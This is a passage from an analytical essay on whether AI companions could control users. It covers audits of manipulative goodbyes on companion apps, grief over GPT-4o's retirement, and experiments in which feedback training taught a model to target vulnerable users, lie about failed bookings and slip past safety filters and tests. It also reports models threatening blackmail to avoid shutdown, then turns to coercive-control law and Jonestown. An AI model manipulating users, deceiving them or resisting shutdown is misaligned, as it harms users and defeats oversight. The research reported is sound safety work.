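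Memory made much less difference than one might expect. People noticed it, rating how well the AI remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, but not more likeable, engaging or helpful. It might matter more after a year, when an AI companion knows things that the user would find tiresome to explain again. In Rusbult's terms, that would be an investment, and four weeks leave little time to build one.

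Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a steering multiplier of 0.5 and fell at 1, the strongest setting, where the AI's warmth seems to have put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, uncomfortably close to the peak. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness and agreement.

A rise in reported sadness is still far from an inability to stop using an app. In the Replika trial described earlier, most participants gave up the app once the study ended.

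### Goodbyes on companion apps

A chatbot can apply more direct pressure when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first examined three sets of real chatbot conversations and found that people said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A goodbye is a clear signal to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention.

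They then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies to the goodbyes and looked for attempts to make the user stay.

| App | Share of replies they judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
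| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies to goodbyes, which shows that a companion app can avoid them. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion described physically stopping the user, for example by grabbing his wrist. In a few, the companion ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation.

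Some of these categories are broad enough to include things a friend might say at the end of an evening, such as "You're leaving already?" On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users may want some of the behavior they recorded, such as a possessive vampire grabbing someone's wrist. But the replies came after only four exchanges, so they were not a response to a long relationship or to a user who had spent weeks asking for jealousy.

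The researchers next tested whether such replies work, in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. People could then press a button to end the conversation immediately, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

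| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Wish to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that she didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 70 |

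All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The reported increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages, which averaged 0.23 after the friendly farewell and 3.60 after the promise of one more thing.

The promise of one more thing made people curious, and everyone in a sample of those who kept chatting after it expressed curiosity. The pushier replies made people angry, and angry people sent more messages, typically to tell Jessie off, but their anger did not make them stay longer. Many people were also just polite. For example, one person whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed suggested talking again after eight that evening. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time people spent chatting. People reported their feelings only after the conversation had ended, so they may partly have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

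Clinging and grabbing strongly increased people's wish to quit the app, while the promise of one more thing did not increase it at all. An app company that wanted to keep people talking without losing customers would learn to use that promise, the tactic that people resent least and that also keeps them longest.

### Why a longer goodbye is not captivity

After the most effective reply, people stayed about 80 seconds longer. They had agreed to spend 15 minutes on a study and had no particular reason to leave right away. In three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. They could leave at any time by pressing a button, whereas when David Molko wanted to leave Boonville, the next bus was at three in the morning.

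The delay also doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A stranger could hold someone for 80 seconds with the same line. People who were dependent would come back the next day against their own judgement, or have nothing else to go to, but none of the experiments followed people for that long. If the promise worked every night for a year, it would take up about eight hours of a user's time, though most people would probably stop falling for it.

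A needy reply makes one exit unpleasant without changing a person's alternatives or what she would lose by leaving. That could still matter to someone who is already attached. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that a companion in apparent distress appeals to the urge to look after others, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone who needs her. If so, guilt should hold attached users much longer than it held Jessie's new acquaintances, but nobody has tested this prediction yet. It would have applied to the woman whose Character.AI persona threatened to kill itself, and she left anyway.

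Knox and colleagues point to a less overt problem: relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint. Courses end and colleagues change jobs, but a companion is available every evening unless the user decides to stop. A user can therefore stay indefinitely without anyone pressuring them to.

Some people who decide to stop using an AI companion find it difficult. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They looked for signs of behavioural addiction, including anxiety after quitting and repeated failure to quit. One user wrote of feeling anxious offline and missing an AI boyfriend, then feeling bad during the chats because he was fake. Disruption to daily life was most often associated with AI coaches (25%), not AI lovers, which suggests that romance isn't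 the only route to heavy reliance. These signs are interpretations of posts, not diagnoses, and people who quit easily have little reason to write about it.

### When the company ends the relationship

Companies have sometimes ended or altered these relationships themselves, and users' reactions suggest how attached they had become. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes users who reported grief comparable to losing a person. No platform had designed a way to end such relationships, so these users had no closure.

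In 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and many users felt that their companions had become different people. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after that change with posts about OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to De Freitas's summary, both changes provoked anger, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. On both platforms, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show such signs and to long for the old version.

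The same researchers asked active Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and they expected to mourn only a beloved pet more. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. People often misjudge how they will feel after a loss, but the difference between the two products is too large to dismiss.

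ChatGPT users nevertheless ran the louder campaign, under the slogan "#keep4o". When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, one Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend of the heart and had cried all morning. OpenAI brought the model back for paying users, then gave them about two weeks' notice that it would retire the model for good on 13 February 2026, the day before Valentine's Day, The Guardian reported.

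Grief was not the only reaction to losing the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of an emotional relationship in about 27%. About 13%, including some of the same posts, concerned practical dependence, such as a business that had built its work around the model and lost it without notice. Many people objected mainly to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studied a larger collection. Of the posts that the researchers could classify, 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o, and about the same share were complaints about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness. Another 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

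Users called the newer models cold, robotic and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint by comparing generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy was not the difference. It treats the campaign as grief over an attachment rather than a judgement about quality. That goes too far, because the people whose work had stopped had an ordinary complaint. Users can also miss a familiar manner that an empathy score doesn't capture, as a patient might miss a retired doctor whose replacement is just as kind.

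Strong grief is good evidence of attachment, but it does not show that the dependence was manufactured, since people also grieve for pets and for the dead. To show that, researchers would need to know whether GPT-4o had reduced these users' alternatives or confidence, or whether they had few alternatives to begin with. Users' posts rarely include this information. They also come from people who cared enough to write in public, and so leave out everyone who switched to GPT-5 without giving it much thought.

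The campaigners most resemble the students in Rusbult's study who kept investing in their relationships until their partners left them. Chatbot users can transfer part of their investment by copying their companion's memories and quirks into another company's model, such as Claude. Users who had done this, or knew they could, told The Guardian that nothing compared to 4o.

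## Who or what would be exercising the control

The company that runs an AI companion sets the terms of access, and users who value the relationship bear the burden of keeping it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it ended relationships that some users had thought were only between themselves and the model. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion apps, describes similar experiences. One user said an update "felt like an unwanted breakup". Another could have recreated the character on a different service but didn't think it would feel like the same companion.

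Someone can have power over another person without controlling them, as most landlords do with their tenants. In an abusive marriage, it is clear who is doing the controlling. With a chatbot, the control could come from the company, unplanned results of training, another person using the chatbot as a tool, or the AI itself.

### Whether control requires intent

Stark described coercive control as designed to subjugate. The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) quotes the British government's definition of controlling behaviour, which also refers to acts "designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent". Read literally, both require someone to intend that result. But Maria's partner may have no such intention and may sincerely think he is protecting her from a dishonest sister. He wants her home by six and wants to know whom she phones,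 and together those wishes amount to controlling her life.

Control does require something that responds to what Maria does, though. A landslide that blocks the road to her sister's house isolates her but doesn't control her, because it would block the road whatever she did. Her partner adjusts to what she does, so if she finds another way to phone her sister, he takes the phone.

Behaviour can also become well suited to its target without anyone intending it. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen. The resemblance evolved because it worked on earlier wasps. A chatbot could similarly acquire a habit of making users feel guilty if training reinforced whatever earned good ratings or longer conversations.

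A person could be controlled without anyone intending it. Intent still matters for blame and for predicting what happens after someone blocks a tactic. A husband who can no longer read his wife's messages may start checking the mileage on her car. If a company filters out messages in which a chatbot pressures departing users to stay, the finished model has no reason to look for a substitute unless it has aims of its own, though another round of training might produce one.

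### A company that profits from engagement

A company would be exercising control if it knew that some behaviour of its AI companion kept people using it against their interests, and left that behaviour in place because it was profitable. The company wouldn't need to care whom its users spend time with.

The audit of goodbyes on companion apps shows that such behaviour is common and that at least one app avoids it, but a generated reply doesn't show whether anyone at the company wanted it. An account-deletion screen is better evidence because an employee normally wrote its fixed text. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a user's complaint about a deletion message that mentioned "the love that we shared". The user guessed that the company knew its app was addictive and expected children to get upset and change their minds. The company's motive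 is unconfirmed, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the wording.

The financial incentive depends on what the company sells. A company that charges a flat fee wants people to renew, but it can lose money on those who talk for many hours. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 10 cents. A subscriber who talks for half an hour a day costs the company $1.50 a month, and one who talks for ten hours a day costs it $30. A company that sells extra messages or advertising earns more the longer people talk. The woman who had to pay to make up with her AI boyfriend was using an app of that kind.

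Internal company records would be better evidence of who is exercising control than transcripts. They could show that staff tested a feature, saw that it made lonely users more dependent and released it anyway. The public evidence supports the narrower claim that companies have sold products that pressure people to stay and have had a commercial reason not to examine the effects too closely.

### Training that rewards manipulation nobody planned

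The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest real case of training going wrong in this direction. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The memory feature made the effects worse in some cases. The company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

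Indiscriminate flattery falls far short of control. Training could produce something closer to control only if some users rewarded replies that harm them, and training found and kept those replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this could happen.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the changed model. They used four kinds of conversation:

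- **Therapy talk:** A user felt tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, and wanted encouragement. The model learned to give it.
- **Booking help:** A booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice on an action:** A user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences.
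- **Political questions:** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every simulated user in these first experiments gave feedback that could reward it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sound advice, and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement to do something harmful. The model learned to give harmful advice to that 2% while treating everyone else properly.

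Suppose 98% of users approve of 70% of careful replies and 20% of harmful ones, while the other 2% approve of 40% of careful replies and 90% of harmful ones. A model that is careful with everyone gets approval 69.4% of the time, and one that is harmful with everyone gets it 21.4% of the time. A model that is harmful only with the 2% gets it 70.4% of the time. In this example, targeting the 2% adds just one percentage point over being careful with everyone, but training still favours it if the model can tell the users apart.

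In the experiment, the model could easily tell susceptible users from the others because it received a description of each user, and the susceptible ones came across as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the model wasn't told that users were gullible. A companion app with months of memory would have much more information about each user.

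Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one. This change came from repeated training on filtered conversations, although it can look like a deliberate change of tactics to avoid detection.

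Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The chatbot will behave well with a safety tester who doesn't resemble those users.

These experiments had no human users, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, the process became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. The model therefore learned to get the next good rating. It was not trained to keep a person using it for a year, and nobody knows whether the same method would teach it to do that.

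### Later tests of training on feedback

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained eleven models in three of the same kinds of conversation. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with them than with the others.

| Kind of conversation | Correlation between model size and selective harm |
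|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Advice on an action | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in therapy conversations but less safe in the other two settings. Further experiments linked this difference to how the conversations were set up. In the therapy conversations, the instructions gave the model a caring role and explicitly described the user's weaknesses. In the other two settings, the model was a general chatbot and had to infer from users' writing whether they wanted validation, an inference that larger models are probably better at making. A general-purpose assistant that people use as a confidant is closer to the general chatbot setting.

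The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best and ten worst conversations from 160, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write, so a model that starts out safe has some protection. Most safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful, although a sycophancy test predicted this well for advice on actions.

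The largest of the eleven models had 14 billion parameters, and several were years old, so the results may not carry over to current models. It is also uncertain how much of this behavior in products comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. The experiments make it credible that training could create a chatbot that exploits a small minority of users, but they don't show that any company has released one.

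### Someone who uses a chatbot to control another person

An abuser or group leader could use a chatbot to control someone. Explaining this requires no new theory of intent, because the intent is his. He needs some control over the chatbot's instructions or the account, a target who trusts the chatbot, and a model that produces the outputs he wants.

Maria's partner might set up an assistant for her on his own account. He could read what she tells it and write standing instructions to play down her complaints about him and remind her how forgetful she is. She would think she was getting an outside view, but if she asked whether it was normal for a man to keep his partner's wages, the assistant would answer as he had instructed.

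The best evidence that an abuser could use a chatbot this way comes from the trials in which most chatbots told to promote conspiracy theories did so persuasively. But those conversations were short, dealt with a belief people were unsure of, and were followed by a correction. An abuser would be trying to change how someone sees her own life, and no correction would follow.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how effectively a model manipulates people separately from how readily it does so. This distinction matters here because an abuser could use a capable, obedient model to manipulate someone even if the model never manipulates anyone on its own initiative.

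A leader could gain even more from a chatbot than a husband could, because it could talk privately with every follower each night, and the leader could read the transcripts if the service allowed it. Robert Edward Grant already sells his followers a chatbot built on his writings, although there is no evidence that he uses it to control anyone.

### A persona that talks of survival and a system with a goal

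Some AI companions beg users not to delete them. Such an AI is pursuing its own aims only if the system that generates the character has a goal that lasts beyond the role-play and chooses its words partly to serve that goal.

A language model's parameters normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. A product's memory feature usually saves text about the user and adds it to later conversations. A goal that persists between conversations must therefore be in the parameters, in saved text, or in the mind of a user who brings it back. The personas of spiralism persisted largely because users saved their words and pasted them into other models. A story about a being that wants to survive can spread this way even if no model wants anything.

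Researchers could test whether a behaviour comes from the character or the system by keeping the model and changing the persona. Suppose a companion pleads with a user not to switch to a rival product. Researchers could clear its memory and have the same model play a cookery assistant for someone who mentions that she is about to switch to a rival. If it wishes her luck, the pleading probably came from the companion character. If it discourages her under every persona, even when this earns it less approval, the system is more likely to have a goal. The researchers would also have to rule out that the company had instructed the model to keep customers.

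In simulated offices that Anthropic set up in 2025, models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. Using information as leverage goes further than making a sad speech. But the researchers had built a scenario in which blackmail was an obvious move, and it took place within a single task, so it is little evidence that a model would spend months making a user dependent.

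Williams and colleagues read their model's written reasoning. Before harmful advice, it usually included a claim that the advice would be good for the user, and it often justified deceiving people for their supposed benefit. These reasons resemble those of Maria's partner. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent.

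There is less evidence for an AI with aims of its own than for the other three possible controllers. Chat logs in which an AI pleads with the user add little, because the AI could be writing a character's lines, as a novelist does, without having such aims.

### Section 76 and the chatbot

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which applies in England and Wales, makes controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence does not require that the abuser set out to dominate anyone. A chatbot can't be a defendant because it is not a legal person, so the table applies the offence to the people and companies behind it.

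| What the prosecution must prove | A man who uses a chatbot on his partner | A company that runs an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| A person repeatedly or continuously behaves in a controlling or coercive way | Yes, if he directs what the chatbot does | A company can count as a person, but a court would have to treat the chatbot's replies as its behaviour |
| The two are personally connected | Yes | Almost certainly not |
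| The behaviour has a serious effect on the victim | Depends on her fear or distress | Depends on the user's fear or distress |
| The defendant knows, or ought to know, that it will have this effect | Usually, since he lives with her | Possibly, if the company has seen warning signs |

The main obstacle is the Act's requirement of a personal connection, which covers people who are or were married, engaged, in a civil partnership or in an intimate personal relationship, as well as relatives and parents of the same child. A woman who regards her AI companion as her husband has no such relationship with its manufacturer.

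A serious effect means either that the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or that she suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her daily life. A man who has happily given up his friends for an AI companion would probably meet neither test, even if the app had persistently encouraged him to do so.

The mental element would be easier to meet. A defendant "ought to know" what a reasonable person with the same information would know, and a company may hold complete transcripts. A defendant who believed he was acting in the other person's best interests has a defence only if his behaviour was also reasonable and the victim did not fear violence, so sincerity alone would not protect Maria's partner from conviction.

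The offence also does not cover high-demand groups. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Domestic Abuse* (2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said the government did not intend to extend it to cults, extremist groups or gangs. She argued that doing so would blur a law designed for personal relationships and make it harder for police to apply.

Some MPs disagree. On 16 November 2026 Sam Carling, a Labour MP, led a Commons debate on high-control religious groups. He described a woman who had joined a church at 13 and been warned by it that the devil would use people close to her to turn her against it, according to The Phoenix Newspaper's *MPs call for action on cults and high control religious groups* (2026). Freethinkers International's *MPs ask for action against abuse in high-control religious groups* (2026) reports that he wanted the law on coercive control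 extended to religious groups. The minister answered that freedom of religion was no excuse for exploiting people, and offered him a meeting with the colleague responsible for safeguarding.

### The Victorian inquiry

The Australian state of Victoria has come closer to a law on groups. *Crossing the Line*, the first volume of a report by the Legal and Social Issues Committee of Victoria's Legislative Assembly, reached the Assembly on 29 July 2026. The committee received 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire, and made 98 findings and 39 recommendations (*Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults*, 2026). It wanted laws to address what groups do, whatever their members believe.

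One of the Victorian inquiry's main recommendations was to make group-based coercive control a crime. The Daily Aus' *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors* reports that the state's Law Reform Commission would have two years to review the options and that laws are targeted for 2029.

The case for an offence resembles Stark's argument about domestic violence. Advocates told a hearing of the Legislative Assembly Legal and Social Issues Committee in December 2025 that existing laws cover some incidents but miss "patterned, cumulative domination". The Australian Christian Lobby told The Daily Aus that existing criminal laws are enough. Fraud, assault and false imprisonment are already crimes, but those laws wouldn't cover a group that orders a member to stop speaking to her parents and assigns someone to check.

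Bitter Winter, a magazine on religious liberty that Introvigne edits, objects that the concepts of "group-based coercion" and "coercive high-control groups" have dubious foundations. It also warns that the recommendations would let anti-cult groups shape professional training. Research on brainwashing partly supports the first objection, since nobody has measured how often groups gain lasting control. Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by defining an offence as a list of specific acts, such as confiscating passports or threatening people who leave. Drafting it would still be difficult, because a strict monastery also takes most of a member's time and limits contact with family. A court would need to consider whether the member knew the rules when he joined and what happens when he asks to leave.

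The committee ended with the old parliament, and the November election brought in a Liberal government, which has six months from July to respond. In *What Happens to the Cult Inquiry Now?*, McIvor (2026), a survivor who campaigned for the reforms, notes that three committee members are now on the government side, but the attorney-general who supported the work lost her seat. Victoria passed a coercive control offence in 2026, but it covers only intimate partners. McIvor's main fear is that the government will quietly let the wider proposal drop.

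Even if the proposed group offence becomes law, it might not apply to an AI companion, because one user and one chatbot are not really a group. It could be more relevant to a leader who gives followers a chatbot.

### Rules on manipulation and companion AI

Rules written for AI don't require the company and the user to be related. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can therefore break the rule without meaning to hurt anyone.

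The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include techniques that a system learned because human feedback rewarded them, although the word "purposefully" might seem to exclude manipulation that emerged from training. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this kind of learning. It would still be hard to prove that a particular reply impaired someone's decision and led to significant harm. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

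California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and mostly covers disclosure and safety. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part, so an operator can comply with the law and still offer a companion that pressures adults to stay when they say goodnight.

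Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with dependence much more directly. They barred providers from making psychological control, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers of emotional companionship had to offer an easy way out and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. The companion that grabbed people's arms in the goodbye experiment would probably have broken that rule. Users were also to get a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, which would mean monitoring some very private conversations more closely.

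### Suits by American states

American states have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which lets them challenge a product's design and marketing without proving that anyone meant to control its users. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was and exposed users to harms including delusions and unhealthy emotional dependence.

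Arizona's allegations come closest to coercive control. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations, and that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information while sometimes discouraging them from telling their parents or friends. If the transcripts support this, they would show isolation and something like confession in the same conversations. OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

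Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and disclosed further details in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes 2025 conversations in which chatbots allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight, told that user to starve themselves and encouraged another user's self-harm. The insults resemble the degradation in Biderman's chart and Stark's cases, but the circumstances of the conversations are unclear, and a few messages can't establish a continuing pattern.

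According to the lawsuit, a user emailed Character.AI's help centre in March 2025 to report a chatbot's abusive replies. This may be the most important detail for the question of responsibility, because the company had then been told about the replies, whatever caused them. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

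### Developers' own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers both adults and minors. The October 2026 version organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a user's instructions are usually the clearest sign of what they value.

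In an AI companion, following a user's instructions can conflict with concern for his agency. If a man asks for a girlfriend who gets upset whenever he logs off, a model that follows his instructions will be clingy in a way that could undermine his agency. The model has to judge whether he is enjoying a story or has stopped going out. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude suggests asking whether a person would endorse their reliance on reflection. Someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming probably would. A man who keeps promising himself that he'll quit his AI companion probably wouldn't, but the model may only talk to him on the evenings when he gives in, so it may not know that he wants to quit.

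A developer also has to notice when its model breaks the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company, despite some testers' doubts, released an update that flattered users.

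## Whether cult leaders are evidence that an AI could control people

Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can run someone's life as an abusive partner or a high-demand group can. People who think it could happen often point to history. More than 900 people died in one day under Jim Jones, who spent much of his time simply talking to them. Written out, the argument is:

1. Some leaders got extreme obedience from ordinary people.
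2. They got it mainly by communicating.
3. An AI can communicate as well as they could, or better.
4. So an AI could get such obedience, and from many people at once.

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AIs have many advantages over human cult leaders, because "a god that actually responds to prayers" is much easier to sell. It also accepts that adults are hard to convert because they already hold competing beliefs.

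Another essay, *levels of superpersuasion*, ranks degrees of persuasive ability and places the charismatic leader third, with Hitler, Rasputin and Steve Jobs as examples. Its objection to the level below is that much human persuasion is an exchange, in which an employer offers money or a new acquaintance offers romance, and an AI can't provide either through intelligence alone. That objection applies at least as well to charismatic leaders.

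*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons to trust an AI that is usually right, and may not notice when it slants something. This argument doesn't rely on charisma, so someone could accept it and still think cult leaders are a poor guide to AI.

Some cult leaders gained extreme obedience, but the well-known ones are those who succeeded, and nobody has counted the would-be prophets who attracted no one. Most members of such groups leave, so the people who obeyed at the end were the ones who had stayed. The famous cases therefore show what unusually successful leaders achieved with their most committed followers. An AI would have to match those leaders' success, or approach so many people that a very low success rate was enough.

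Good evidence supports the claim that an AI can communicate as well as a person in short written conversations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems reliably beat expert humans at changing people's views on policy and the amount they would give to charity. The humans matched the AI only when the researchers put artificial limits on it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. But changing one's mind about a tax requires no sacrifice, whereas Jones's followers gave him their pensions and moved to another continent. Whether conversation alone can lead people to make such sacrifices depends on how cult leaders got their followers to make them.

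### Jonestown

On 18 November 1978, 918 Americans died at or near Jonestown, the Guyana settlement of the Californian church Peoples Temple. *40 years after Jonestown massacre, ex-members describe Jim Jones* (Effron and DelaRosa, 2018) reports that 907 of them died from poison, including nearly 300 children.

Deborah Layton Blakey, the Temple's former financial secretary, had warned the US government five months earlier. *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey* describes a settlement full of armed guards, where nobody could leave except on an assignment. Most people worked in the fields from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a shorter day on Sundays, and ate mainly rice. Jones talked over the loudspeakers for about six hours a day, sometimes while people were trying to sleep, and held long meetings six nights a week.

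At least once a week, sirens woke everyone for a "white night", and about fifty people with rifles went from cabin to cabin to make sure they got up. On one of these nights Jones had the residents line up and drink what he said was poison, then told them it had been a loyalty test. Blakey drank it too. She was so exhausted and miserable by then that she no longer cared whether she lived.

Blakey had turned against the Temple, which denied much of her account. In its notes for a reply, *Refutation of Blakey affidavit*, the Temple claimed that residents worked in four shifts and that only about 70 people worked in the fields. Kilduff (1978), in *Grim Report From Jungle*, reported public beatings and 50 armed guards, but his source was Blakey, so his report does not independently confirm her account. Time's *Cult of Death* provides better support because people who fled on the last day also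 described the white nights and the fake poison, and one recalled Jones claiming he had permission to shoot anybody who tried to leave.

Rebecca Moore's *The Last To Die* (1985) reconstructs the final two days of Jonestown. Congressman Leo Ryan came with reporters and members' relatives to find out how the residents were being treated. One reporter thought everyone looked healthy, and he could see why someone might want to live there. Blakey had warned that the Temple improved the food and shortened the working day when visitors came.

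Eleven residents escaped on 18 November by pretending to go on a picnic, and fifteen more chose to leave with Ryan. Gunmen from the Temple attacked Ryan's party at the airstrip and killed him, three journalists and one of the people leaving. Jones gathered the remaining residents and told them soldiers would soon arrive and torture any survivors. Guards with guns and crossbows surrounded the area. The children died first. Skip Roberts, a Guyanese police chief, thought Jones had planned it that way, and asked, "Who would want to live after that?" Survivors saw nurses forcing poison on a girl who kept spitting it out, and Jones pulling reluctant people forward.

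Nobody knows how many adults at Jonestown took the poison willingly. Leslie Mootoo, a Guyanese pathologist, told reporters that about 700 of the dead had been murdered. Moore explains in *The Forensic Investigation of Jonestown Conducted by Dr. Leslie Mootoo* why Mootoo's figures are unreliable. He had about one full day at the settlement and tested at most 70 bodies, but later claimed to have examined 187 people killed by injection. In 1985 Moore herself repeated his claim that at least 70 people had been injected. Her sister Annie was among the dead, so she isn't a detached observer, but her case against Mootoo relies on cables and sworn testimony that readers can check. She accepts that the children were murdered and that some people were injected against their will.

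About a third of the people who died from poison were children, whose deaths are not evidence of obedience. Many of the adults had spent months exhausted and under guard, and some had just watched their children die. Their obedience was therefore very different from obedience gained mainly by talking.

Force doesn't explain everything either. According to Odell Rhodes, a survivor, the first person to come forward was a young mother, who poisoned her baby and then herself. Jones also couldn't guard the settlement alone. About fifty people carried rifles for him, and he must have won most of them over without force. So he may have used communication to gain the loyalty of a small group, which then controlled everyone else.

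An AI could in principle do the same, but it would need people willing to act for it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that such people have already been easy to find. The users who posted manifestos for their AI personas are only a partial example, because posting a manifesto is far easier than threatening one's neighbours with a rifle.

### The members in Georgetown

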